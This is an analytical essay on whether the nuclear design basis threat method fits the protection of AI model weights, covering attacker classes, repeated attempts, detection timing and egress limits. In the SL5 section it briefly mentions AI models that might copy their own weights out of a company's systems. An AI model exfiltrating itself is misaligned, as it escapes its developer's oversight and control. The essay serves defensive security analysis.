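# Where the nuclear design basis threat breaks down for protecting AI model weights

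## What a design basis threat is and what it takes for granted

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The term comes from reactor engineering, where the design basis is the set of events, such as an earthquake of a given strength, that a plant must survive. In security, the event is an attack by a group of a certain size and skill, with certain weapons and tools and perhaps help from someone on the staff. Officials write the description, the organisation that runs the site (the operator) builds protection to match it, and a regulator judges whether the protection would stop that attacker.

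AI companies now guard the weights of frontier models, the numbers that the most capable AI systems learn in training. Governments might also want to keep these weights from thieves. As with nuclear material, their theft could mostly harm people outside the organisation that holds them. The differences begin with what is being guarded, and seeing which of them matter requires a closer look at nuclear practice.

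The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which states agree common guidance on nuclear security, added the design basis threat to its recommendations in 1999 and published a first guide to it in 2009. By 2016 the agency was planning a replacement. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), the planning paper for that work, gives cyber-attack as one of the main reasons, since the 1999 recommendations did not deal with computer security and the 2009 guide did little more than list "cyber skills" among attacker traits. Experts the agency consulted thought the method applied in principle to any credible threat and only needed more detail on hackers. That is mildly encouraging for extending it to AI, though the experts were adding a new kind of attacker while the asset stayed the same.

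The replacement is the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Its glossary defines a design basis threat as the attributes and characteristics of people, inside or outside the organisation, who might attempt theft or sabotage, "against which a physical protection system is designed and evaluated". So the engineer who plans a fence and the inspector who later judges whether it is good enough work from the same text. IAEA guidance does not bind states, but many have built it into their national rules.

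### The cycle

The state first decides which bodies will assess threats, write the design basis threat, and regulate. Intelligence services, police, the military, customs and the nuclear regulator then pool what they know about anyone who might want to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. They discard what they do not find credible and record the rest, including motives, intentions and capabilities, in a national threat assessment. The IAEA asks them to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because protection built only for known threats may fail against later ones.

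A designated authority turns this assessment into a design basis threat. It first screens out attackers who could not cause unacceptable radiological harm and those who show neither motive nor intention, though it is warned not to drop a highly capable group merely because the group seems uninterested. The authority ignores protection already on the site at this stage, because otherwise it might leave out an attacker whom the existing guards could stop, and the operator could then remove the guards because the description did not include that attacker.

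The authority next sorts the remaining attackers into types and gives each type a set of traits that could realistically occur together, rather than combining the worst traits of all of them. It then makes open policy adjustments, raising the assumed capabilities to add a safety margin, and it may lower them after weighing costs against benefits. After that it adapts the description to the site's location, layout and any local adversaries, takes comments from those affected, and settles the text. A design basis threat therefore draws on a good deal of intelligence, but it is ultimately a decision about how much protection to require.

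The operator receives the description, which the IAEA wants everyone to treat as sensitive (it would show a reader which attacks the site does not have to stop). The operator and the regulator work out attack scenarios that fit the description. The operator then designs protection that would defeat those scenarios and describes it in a security plan. The site can run once the regulator has evaluated and approved the plan.

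A design basis threat is the more demanding approach, and it needs competent people at both the state and the operator. The IAEA suggests it above all for theft of Category 1 material, the top class of nuclear material, and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences. For lesser hazards, a state can write a looser document called a representative threat statement, keep it to itself, and tell operators which measures to install.

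The next step is review, for which the IAEA gives every 12 to 18 months as an example of a suitable interval. It also lists events that should prompt an earlier review, including an attack anywhere that changes the assessment of the threat, a change in the law, or a site starting to use more highly enriched material. A review need not lead to a revision. For new information that cannot wait for a review, the state can define raised alert levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators must take.

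The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, sets one design basis threat for sabotage and another for theft. A saboteur can do damage where the material is, while a thief also has to get out with it.

Attacks stronger than those in the design basis threat are "beyond the design basis" and are the state's responsibility. The IAEA has each state set a level of attacker capability above which an operator's own resources might not be enough. Above that level, the operator's role is to assist the state.

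### What a thief of model weights gets

A model's weights are the product of its developer's computing power, training data and algorithmic refinements. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND explained that using stolen weights takes far less than reproducing them. A rival would need all those inputs to reproduce the weights, and RAND cited training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. These figures are from 2024 and newer models have long overtaken the ones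 they describe, but the gap between making and using a model matters more than the exact amounts.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Most people use a frontier model through a website or an application programming interface (API), and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts, but can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is in the weights, and whoever holds the weights can modify them. In a report on models with openly available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that there is less capacity to monitor their use and misuse than that of models people can reach only through an API or a web page.

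RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Guarding particular copies is pointless once the weights are public, so protection matters only for models that developers have chosen to keep closed. The weights of these models run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot or prevent, but they also have to stay online to serve customers, which makes them hard to isolate.

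RAND's report contains the nearest thing the AI field has to a shared description of attackers. It sorts them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable states, though RAND presents these more as thresholds along a continuum than as separate kinds of people. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. According to the summary that RAND (2024) issued with the report, an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 percent chance. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, gathered from interviews and workshops. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks, not as requirements or part of a compliance regime, and some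 of the measures against the strongest states were not yet feasible when it wrote. A developer can therefore choose which level to aim for, whereas the state tells a nuclear operator which attacker to plan for.

### Five things the practice takes for granted

The IAEA does not list its assumptions about the thing under guard, so the list below is inferred from how the cycle works. The first assumption is clear from the guide's judgment that a cyber-attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, whereas one could be enough to steal model weights.

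1. The asset is a physical object in a known place, so a thief has to come to it and carry it away. Weights are a file that may exist in several copies, and an attacker can copy it out over a network without entering the building.

2. Somebody can notice that it has gone, because operators measure their stock and check it against the records (material accounting). A thief who copies weights leaves the original exactly where it was.

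3. Its type and mass fix its danger, which lets officials sort material into categories in advance and leave it there. The danger of a model depends on what it can do, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that tests AI models, shows developers promising stronger protection for weights as tests find more dangerous abilities.

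4. One state licenses whoever holds it and can take the licence away. Rival companies in more than one country hold frontier weights, and they do not need a nuclear-style licence to possess them.

5. Few people can reach it, and somebody has vetted them. Weights are in frequent use by large research staffs, and in 2024 RAND still had to list cutting the number of people with authorised access among the steps that few developers had taken.

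Nuclear practice also allows for exceptions to these assumptions. The model description at the back of the IAEA guide leaves room for an insider who helps the attackers and for a theft spread over a long period. The ordinary case, though, is still a guarded object that an outsider has to reach.

Weights are also the easiest of an AI company's assets to compare to nuclear material. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that adapts the five classes and levels to the know-how behind AI progress, says this knowledge generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact. It is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and someone can give part of it away in a short conversation. Weights, by contrast, are one identifiable file that the owner can keep in a few places and monitor. If the nuclear practice breaks down for weights, it probably won't help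 much with the company's other assets.

### Who has compared the two

Most of the comparison so far between nuclear and AI security concerns how regulators make firms comply. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare US nuclear reactor regulation with the regimes for chemical plants, the power grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. They group nuclear power with the industries where a security failure hurts the public more than the firm, so the firm has too little reason of its own to pay for protection. They also stress that a company cannot run a nuclear plant without a licence from the NRC, which can modify, suspend or revoke it. No regulator had that power over the AI industry, which they called largely unregulated.

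They also note that nuclear energy and electric power have precedents showing how a private firm's security lapse could seriously harm society, while AI had few in 2025. How strict AI security rules should be therefore depends heavily on how dangerous policymakers believe the models are. The researchers acknowledge that there was too little public data on security performance to say which regimes work best, and that they spoke with relatively few current employees of AI labs.

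IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* borrows from ordinary computer security. One of its approaches compiles the tactics that attackers have used or plausibly could use, much like a national threat assessment but not conducted by a state. No published work seems to have examined whether each part of the design basis threat works for model weights.

The most concrete proposal in Mitch and colleagues follows nearly the same steps as the nuclear cycle. They sketch a law under which developers of the highest-risk models would assess their own vulnerabilities and write a security plan, a federal body would review it, and government teams would then attack the company's systems to see whether the plan holds. None of these steps requires the asset to be physical, so they carry over to weights almost unchanged. The proposal differs from the nuclear cycle in how it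 treats the threat. Its example of a standard is that a developer must keep "sophisticated nation-state actors" from gaining access to its weights, which names a type of attacker without describing it. The standard also makes a company responsible for stopping the kind of opponent that the IAEA would mostly leave to the state.

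## The description of the attacker, and testing against it

The United States publishes an outline of its design basis threat for civilian nuclear sites in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The attackers may come as one group through a single entry point, as several groups through several, or as individuals spread among them, and they may use force, stealth or deception. They have good training, including military training, know enough to find the particular equipment they need, and are "willing to kill or be killed". They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and silenced automatic weapons that are accurate at long range, and have land and water vehicles. Someone on the staff may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fight. The NRC also includes an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land, another on water, and a cyber attack.

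The public text contains nothing more about the cyber attack, and it omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. Its lists for theft and sabotage match almost word for word. But the NRC assumes a stronger attacker for theft than for sabotage, according to Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*. The difference is presumably in the values the NRC keeps secret.

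Their working paper, from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin, collects what has become public about those values. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC assumed a team of three attackers and an insider who supplied information but did not fight. One press report put the later figure at five or six attackers, possibly with an insider or two. The Department of Energy, which runs sites holding nuclear weapons and weapons material, reportedly assumed an attacking force three times as large as the NRC did. These figures are unofficial and more than a decade old.

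A fixed description of the attacker settles in advance what a site must defend against. The bullet-resistant shields at US power reactors, for example, would not stop armour-piercing rounds from a .50-calibre rifle. The operator has to buy better shields if the description includes that rifle, and otherwise an inspector cannot fault the existing ones. Without any description, an operator could dismiss every failed test as unrealistic, and an inspector could fail any site by imagining a stronger opponent. Kirkham and Kuperman point out that the description also gives a baseline for judging proposed changes to the defences, a profile to compare with new intelligence, and a common level of protection for the sites under one agency. The NRC requires defences to hold with "high assurance", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, and that standard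 would mean little without a stated opponent.

### Weapons and resources

RAND's five classes of operational capacity serve a similar purpose for model weights, but they describe an attacker by the resources behind an operation. The table gives the rough upper limit of each class, from the definitions RAND reprinted in its later report on algorithmic insights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
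|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
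| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have much less money and skill than the other attackers in the class but already have access. RAND put them there because robust defence against them takes a comparable investment. Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. In its original report, RAND (2024) acknowledged that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in many ways, and accepted this to allow a rough comparison.

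*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses one point on the scale, the OC5 attacker, as its main adversary and describes it in nearly RAND's words. The standard is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. It lists the routes this attacker might take, including insiders, the supply chain, physical intrusion, networks, side channels (stray signals that leak information) and inputs crafted to compromise AI systems. The draft is probably the closest thing so far to a design basis threat for model weights, though companies don't have to follow it.

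Some attributes in RAND's description match those in section 73.1. Both descriptions state the attackers' skill, allow for inside help and include physical intrusion. Both also involve a number of people. In a nuclear description, the number counts the people who come through the fence, and the guards have to outfight them. But RAND's thousand people are a measure of labour, and most of them might never go near the target.

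RAND's five classes of attacker don't cover guns, explosives or vehicles. RAND separately lists 38 ways to attack, which it calls attack vectors. These include an armed break-in and a military takeover, but RAND doesn't specify weapons for either. The five classes also leave out whether attackers would risk their lives. RAND instead asked the experts who scored each attack's feasibility to consider whether an attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk.

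Conversely, section 73.1 does not mention money, time or the infrastructure that attackers built beforehand. These matter much less in a raid that lasts minutes or hours than in an intrusion that may last months. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues also treat AI models that might copy themselves out of a company's systems as a distinct kind of insider, a danger that plutonium does not pose. This version has no measures designed specifically for such models.

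Describing an attacker by weapons makes design and testing easier, because an engineer can design a wall to stop a named rifle, while a budget of ten million dollars doesn't specify which weapon the wall must stop. Describing an attacker by resources leaves the method open, so an attacker who changes method still fits the description. RAND tried to get both benefits by scoring each attack vector for each class of attacker. A developer can then look up which attacks to expect from a given class, if the list of vectors is complete and the scores are sound.

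Nuclear security planners also sometimes rank attackers and then choose a cut-off. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the US Department of Defense sorts adversaries into classes by their known capabilities and decides which classes its nuclear weapons sites must withstand.

### One assault or many attempts

A nuclear description of the attacker is used to test whether the defences would stop a single attempt, because attackers who are willing to die may get only one. Physical attackers do sometimes survive a failure. In November 2007, four gunmen spent 45 minutes inside the Pelindaba nuclear site in South Africa and broke into its emergency control centre, then fled when an alarm went off. Another four tried and failed to get in from the other side. But both groups had to expose themselves to armed guards, and an attempt like that puts everyone on alert.

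A remote attacker who fails may lose only an account, a server or a piece of software. Trying again is also cheap for a state that has already paid for its tools and staff because, as RAND notes, it can use the same capabilities many times. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though that covers all their targets, not just AI companies.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *k* the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

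1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. By the thirty-fifth attempt, the attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded. To keep the chance over 50 attempts to 2 percent, the defender would have to cut the chance per attempt fiftyfold, to about 0.04 percent.

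The formula assumes that *p* never changes and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Real attempts against the same company have a lot in common, which can make repetition much less useful. Suppose 4 companies in 100 have a flaw that attackers can exploit half the time, and the other 96 have no usable flaw. The average chance of success per attempt is still 2 percent. But 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once against a weak company and never against the others, so the chance of at least one success against a company picked at random is about 4 percent.

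The chance of a successful attack also depends on how much each side learns from failed attempts. If attackers learn enough from each failure to add 0.2 percentage points to their next chance, 50 attempts starting at 2 percent have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If defenders instead reduce the next chance by a tenth after every failed attempt, the chance of at least one success falls to 18 percent. Both learning rates are invented, but they show how much depends on who learns faster. Defenders can learn only from attempts they notice, and RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled groups that settle inside a network and stay there, go undiscovered for years. Attackers can usually tell when an attempt has failed. I expect this to favour the attacker in most campaigns against software, whereas after a raid on a nuclear site both sides know what happened.

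Each attempt counted in *k* should be a whole operation, because that is what RAND's estimates cover. An operation by a thousand people over several years already includes many separate tries, so counting those tries again in *k* would exaggerate the danger. Even the most advanced states run OC5 operations infrequently, so repetition is probably a bigger problem with OC4 attackers, who are strong enough to have a real chance of success each time and can come back often. Neither section 73.1 nor the SL5 draft's statement of its main adversary includes a rate of attack.

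### What a passed test is worth

The NRC tests the security of power reactors with live exercises in which mock attackers try to defeat the guards. The mock attackers can imitate the described attacker fairly well, because the testers know which weapons and tools that attacker has, and a wall that stops a bullet today will probably stop it next month. Software is harder to test in this way because the attacker may use a flaw that the testers don't know about and so can't try. One example is a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor and the wider security community are still unaware of.

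RAND assumes that security experts do not know about some attack vectors, especially those that states use, and cites many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. The SL5 draft likewise assumes an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. A commercial test team that works from public knowledge cannot simulate this attacker.

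Even with known methods, a test in which every attack fails is weak evidence that the chance of success is very small. Testers would need about 150 independent attempts without a success to be 95 percent confident that the chance per attempt was below 2 percent, and more than 7,000 to be equally confident that it was below 0.04 percent. Nuclear inspectors don't stage thousands of raids either, but they know a good deal about how walls and weapons behave. Nobody has comparable knowledge of every flaw in large, frequently changing software. A test attack that succeeds is still valuable, because the developer can then fix the flaw.

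RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are based on the opinions of 32 experts, so they cannot replace testing. Most of the experts who commented addressed only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attacker in the SL5 draft.

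The scores are for attacks on an average technology company that has only widely available security, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A score therefore isn't the chance that someone steals the weights of a well-defended developer, and putting it straight into the formula for repeated attempts would give a meaningless result.

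The scores are also coarse. Judging by the under-20 and over-80 percent figures in RAND's summary, each step seems to cover about 20 percentage points. If so, a 0.1 percent chance and a 19 percent chance would get the same score. Over 50 independent attempts, the formula turns a 0.1 percent chance into about 5 percent and a 19 percent chance into near-certainty.

RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which security level. A defence against an attack starts at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so on the scores alone, defences against them would start only at SL4 or SL5. A developer at SL3 could then be exposed to attacks that rarely work but that many criminal groups might try. RAND did warn that many attempts raise the total chance of success, and it adjusted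 the levels after further expert advice, which may have partly corrected this problem.

### The argument inside nuclear security

Some critics of fixed descriptions of the attacker in nuclear security complain that officials trim them to what operators can afford. Kirkham and Kuperman report that NRC staff wanted the post-2001 description to include rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre rifles, and that the final version left both out after the industry commented. The industry also persuaded the NRC to reduce the size of the vehicle bomb, on the grounds that defending against the original would not be "reasonable or practical".

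The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, replied that reactor containments already protect against the grenades. Kirkham and Kuperman answered that attackers could use grenades to get into a plant and then do damage by other means, and that if plants could already cope with grenades, the NRC would have had no reason to drop them from the design basis threat. Their argument seems stronger, at least on the public record. The NRC says that security means balancing risk against cost and that zero risk is impossible. By law, however, it is not supposed to consider costs when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires.

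The same dispute arose over the number of attackers. Before 2001, the NRC kept the assumed team small, in part because intelligence agencies thought they would detect a conspiracy of more than a few people. In 2001, nineteen hijackers in four teams went undetected. Critics wanted the description to reflect all nineteen, or at least a squad of 12 to 14. The Nuclear Energy Institute replied that the hijackings were four separate attacks by small groups. Both readings fit the facts, which suggests that past attacks alone cannot determine how strong the described attacker should be.

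In an unpublished draft that Kirkham and Kuperman cite, Edward Blandford, Per Peterson and Robert Powell also criticise the method for taking the probability of each attack as given, although stronger defences against one kind of attack will push attackers towards another. They would instead use game theory to estimate how much an attacker could expect to gain from each target, and reduce the largest gains first. Kirkham and Kuperman reply that a state cannot estimate those gains reliably, and that such models usually assume attackers know the defences perfectly. Al Qaeda, however, gave up the idea of attacking a nuclear plant in its 2001 operation because it wrongly believed that the authorities had restricted the airspace and would shoot down any plane.

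That reply is weaker for model weights, because an attacker on a network can probe the defences, see how they respond and try something else. The attacker's information is still imperfect, but it can improve with every attempt, so the criticism that fixed descriptions ignore adaptation applies more strongly to software than to reactors. Describing an attacker by resources helps a little, since it doesn't tie the defender to particular weapons. But the developer still has to choose which attack vectors to defend against, and an attacker will look for the ones the developer neglected.

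Critics also object that a fixed description concentrates on the most severe attack and neglects likelier ones. Reactor safety once had the same fault, because engineers designed for the worst credible accident and paid little attention to how often different accidents happen. They later adopted methods that estimate the probability of each accident. Kirkham and Kuperman accept that this and the other criticisms have some merit, but conclude that, on the information available, the design basis threat is not obviously less efficient than the alternatives. Their main proposal is to keep it and use the same description at every US site where an attack could be catastrophic.

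A description of the attacker is still useful for protecting model weights, but its contents would have to change. It would need to state the attackers' resources, the number of operations of each class that a developer should expect in a year, and the total chance of theft that is tolerable over that year. Testing against the description can still find flaws, but it cannot certify that a developer is safe from the attacker described.

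## Detecting, delaying and stopping a theft when the asset can be copied

Once a nuclear site has a description of its attacker, analysts assess whether the site's protection would defeat that attacker, largely by looking at time. No site can post guards at every wall, so barriers have to delay the attackers until guards arrive. The delay helps only once the guards know about the attack.

### The race between attackers and guards

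The usual calculation appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), teaching material for an international course from a US government laboratory. Protection has three functions. Detection means sensing an intrusion and checking that the alarm is genuine. Delay is the time that fences, walls and locks add to the attackers' work. Response means that guards reach the attackers and stop them. The effectiveness of the protection against an attack along one route is:

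P_E = P_I × P_N

P_I is the probability of interruption, the chance that enough guards confront the attackers before they finish. P_N is the probability of neutralisation, the chance that the guards then win by capturing the attackers, killing them or making them flee.

An alarm counts towards P_I only if the attackers still have more work ahead of them than the guards' response takes. The response time includes checking the alarm, alerting the guards and getting enough of them into position. The last alarm on the route that leaves enough time is the critical detection point. If d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ are the chances of detection at each alarm as far as that point, and the alarms work independently, then:

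P_I = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

In a worked example from Sandia National Laboratories, saboteurs must get through a fence and two doors, and the guards need four minutes to respond. Each door's alarm sounds only after the saboteurs open it.

| Saboteurs' task | Minutes it takes | Chance of an alarm at the end | Minutes of work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fence | 1 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Run to the building | 0.2 | 0 | 8.5 |
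| Open the outer door | 2 | 60% | 6.5 |
| Run to the inner area | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Open the inner door | 5 | 90% | 1 |
| Sabotage the target | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outer door's alarm leaves 6.5 minutes, so the guards arrive with 2.5 minutes to spare. The inner door has the better sensor, but its alarm leaves only one minute, so the guards arrive three minutes too late. The probability of interruption, P_I, is therefore 60 percent, even though the chance that at least one alarm sounds is 96 percent. If the guards won 80 percent of the resulting fights (a figure added here for illustration), the system's overall effectiveness, P_E, would be 48 percent.

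Adding a fence sensor with a 90 percent chance of detection raises P_I to 96 percent. P_I would also reach 96 percent if the inner door's alarm sounded when the saboteurs started on the door, because the six minutes of work remaining would give the guards enough time to respond. This would require no change to the door, the sensor's accuracy or the guards. At the original site, P_I would fall to zero if the guards needed seven minutes.

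For theft, the calculation also covers the way out. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, another US training module, has an example in which five armed attackers steal two containers of highly enriched uranium in 155 seconds, while the guards need 140 seconds to respond. The sensors on the two doors would very probably go off, but staff have no cameras there to confirm the alarms, and by then the thieves need 100 seconds or less to finish. The module proposes adding cameras so that staff can confirm an alarm at once, a second hardened door, which adds 25 seconds, and restraints on the containers, which add 60. The thieves would then need 160 seconds to finish after the alarm at the building's entrance, 20 more than the guards need, and the site's rating rises from "very low" to "very high". Most of the added delay comes from the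 restraints, which slow the thieves after they have reached the uranium.

A site is only as secure as its weakest path, so analysts use the lowest P_E of any path as the P_E for the whole site. There may be hundreds of paths. If analysts count both the way in and the way out, the number of paths is the square of the number of ways in.

Sandia National Laboratories taught students to calculate P_I, estimate P_N with a crude model and multiply the two, but called this shortcut "now-discredited". Analysts in the United States were instead writing detailed scenarios and running simulations and exercises, which the course had no time for. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022), a draft sent to member states for review, still gives the formula as one of two ways to find the weakest path. The rule about timing doesn't depend on the shortcut and is more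 useful for model weights.

### The same calculation for a file

The IAEA draft leaves computer security to other guidance, except for attacks that combine cyber and physical methods. Gordon and Wyss (2005), two Sandia analysts, compared two methods for extending P_E to sites whose physical security depends on computers, but they were concerned with how a cyber-attack affects locks and alarms. Using P_E when the target is a file, as below, extrapolates from nuclear practice and is not an established method.

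An intruder might spend months inside a company's network before reaching the weights, but none of that time counts as delay if nobody has noticed the intrusion. A nuclear analyst would ignore undetected time for the same reason. The one delay that a thief on the network cannot avoid is the time it takes to send the file out:

time = file size ÷ rate at which data can leave

The file size depends on the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and how many bytes each one uses. Mistral Large 4, for example, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte each or 2.1 terabytes at two. One terabyte is therefore a reasonable round figure for a large model, and sending it at one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours.

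The next table adds a response time. It assumes, for illustration, that the developer needs four hours from the first alarm to confirm that a theft is under way and cut the connection.

| Rate at which data can leave | Time to send one terabyte | Latest alarm that is still in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | None |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 18 hours after the start |
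| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 9.1 days after the start |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 92 days after the start |

At the fastest rate, even an alarm at the first byte would come too late, like the one on the inner door, while at the slowest rate an alarm in the third month would still be in time. A faster response also helps. If the developer could cut the connection within an hour, an alarm in the first 70 minutes would be in time even at one gigabit per second.

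Slowing the transfer also gives monitoring more chances to detect the theft. If monitoring has a 5 percent chance each day of spotting it, the chance of spotting it before the transfer finishes is about 99 percent for a 92-day transfer and less than 5 percent for a 22-hour one. With a daily chance of 0.5 percent, the 92-day figure falls to about 37 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that each day's chance of detection is independent. Monitoring that cannot recognise the attacker's method on the first day will probably still miss it on day 90, and a slow transfer is also easier to hide in ordinary traffic.

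P_N changes more than P_I, because there is no fight. Nuclear practice also has a case without a fight. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that when analysts assess a non-violent insider, they typically look only at detection and its confirmation, because that person will stop when confronted. A remote thief will not stop, and may be in a country that will not make an arrest. The developer can only cut the connection and try to remove the intruder from its systems. For weights, P_N is therefore the chance that the developer closes every route and the thief cannot come back.

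A thief who comes back may not have to start again. Guards who stop a nuclear thief at the fence recover all the material the thief is carrying, but a developer that cuts a connection can't recover the data already copied. A thief who is cut off three times, each time after copying a different third of the file, has the whole file. The closest nuclear case is what the IAEA calls protracted theft, in which an insider might falsify the accounting records and repeatedly take small amounts. A developer would therefore need to add up everything that may have leaked from a given model, because checking each transfer separately would miss the total.

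Several things can shorten the time a thief needs to copy the weights out. Developers often store models at lower precision, using fewer bits per parameter, to make them cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up about half a terabyte, and the time falls by half. A thief might also use several routes at once, and a separate cap on each route doesn't limit the total. Removable media avoid the network, so the developer then depends on physical protection, such as searches at the door and controls on who can connect a device.

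The weakest route may also start outside the data centre, where a limit on the centre's outgoing traffic does not protect the weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to keep them increasingly inside data centres.

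### When the thief gets away

When thieves get nuclear material past the fence, the state can still pursue them, search for the material and take it back. The IAEA has separate guidance on locating and recovering such material. The thieves also have only what they carried. In the Oak Ridge example, they need two containers to reach their goal. If they give some of their plutonium to another group, they have less left, and the total mass still limits how many weapons the groups can make.

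A thief cannot increase a stolen quantity of plutonium by buying more equipment, but can give complete copies of stolen model weights to any number of people and still have one. If the police arrest the thief and seize a disk, they cannot tell whether it held the only copy, so nobody can reliably recover every copy. The main limit on using the weights is computing power, and a holder who has little of it today can get more later.

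The loss of recovery changes how good the protection needs to be. If R is the chance of getting stolen material back before anyone uses it, the chance that an attack ends in lasting harm is:

(1 − P_E) × (1 − R)

Suppose P_E, the probability that the protection system stops an attack, is 90 percent at a nuclear site. If the state recovers stolen material half the time, 5 percent of attacks end in permanent loss. For weights, the chance of recovery is close to zero, so about 10 percent of attacks would end in permanent loss at the same P_E, and a developer would need a P_E of about 95 percent to match the nuclear site. The 90 percent P_E and the 50 percent recovery rate are invented, and the real chance of recovering plutonium may be much lower than half. Repeated attempts make the gap more serious, because one success is enough to lose the weights permanently.

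If plutonium is stolen from a nuclear site, the state can still search for it. An AI developer has only its own defences, so calculating whether a theft can be detected and stopped in time matters more for weights than for plutonium. The developer's most valuable measures are those that slow the transfer or make the stolen file useless.

### Putting the delay back

The most direct way to restore delay is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits, which its *Activating ASL3 Protections* described as preliminary. They cap the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected the caps eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights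 out before detection, even after breaking into much of its network.

That aim applies the nuclear timing rule to a file. Most defences try to keep the attacker out, but a strict egress limit still works after the attacker is inside. The size of the weights also helps to slow a theft, much as the restraints on the uranium containers do. Anthropic reported that setting the limits also forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. This may have been as useful as the limits themselves, because a company needs to know its normal traffic to recognise abnormal traffic.

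Limiting outgoing data is difficult mainly because an AI company sells its output. If customers receive one terabyte of text a day from a data centre, the limit must be at least the average rate of about 93 megabits per second. A thief who took over the whole flow could have a terabyte of weights in a day, but customers would get no answers and somebody would notice quickly. A more careful thief would use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If that gap were 10 megabits per second, stealing a terabyte would take about nine days. However, a limit high enough for the busiest hour leaves a wide gap in quiet hours. A tight limit is much easier to set on systems that hold weights but don't serve customers.

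Limits are also weak against the people who can most easily avoid the network. The security standard that Anthropic applied in May 2025 covered criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, among others. It excluded states that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable backing, and employees who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard required partners that host the models to have equivalent controls, because a limit at one site doesn't protect a copy at another.

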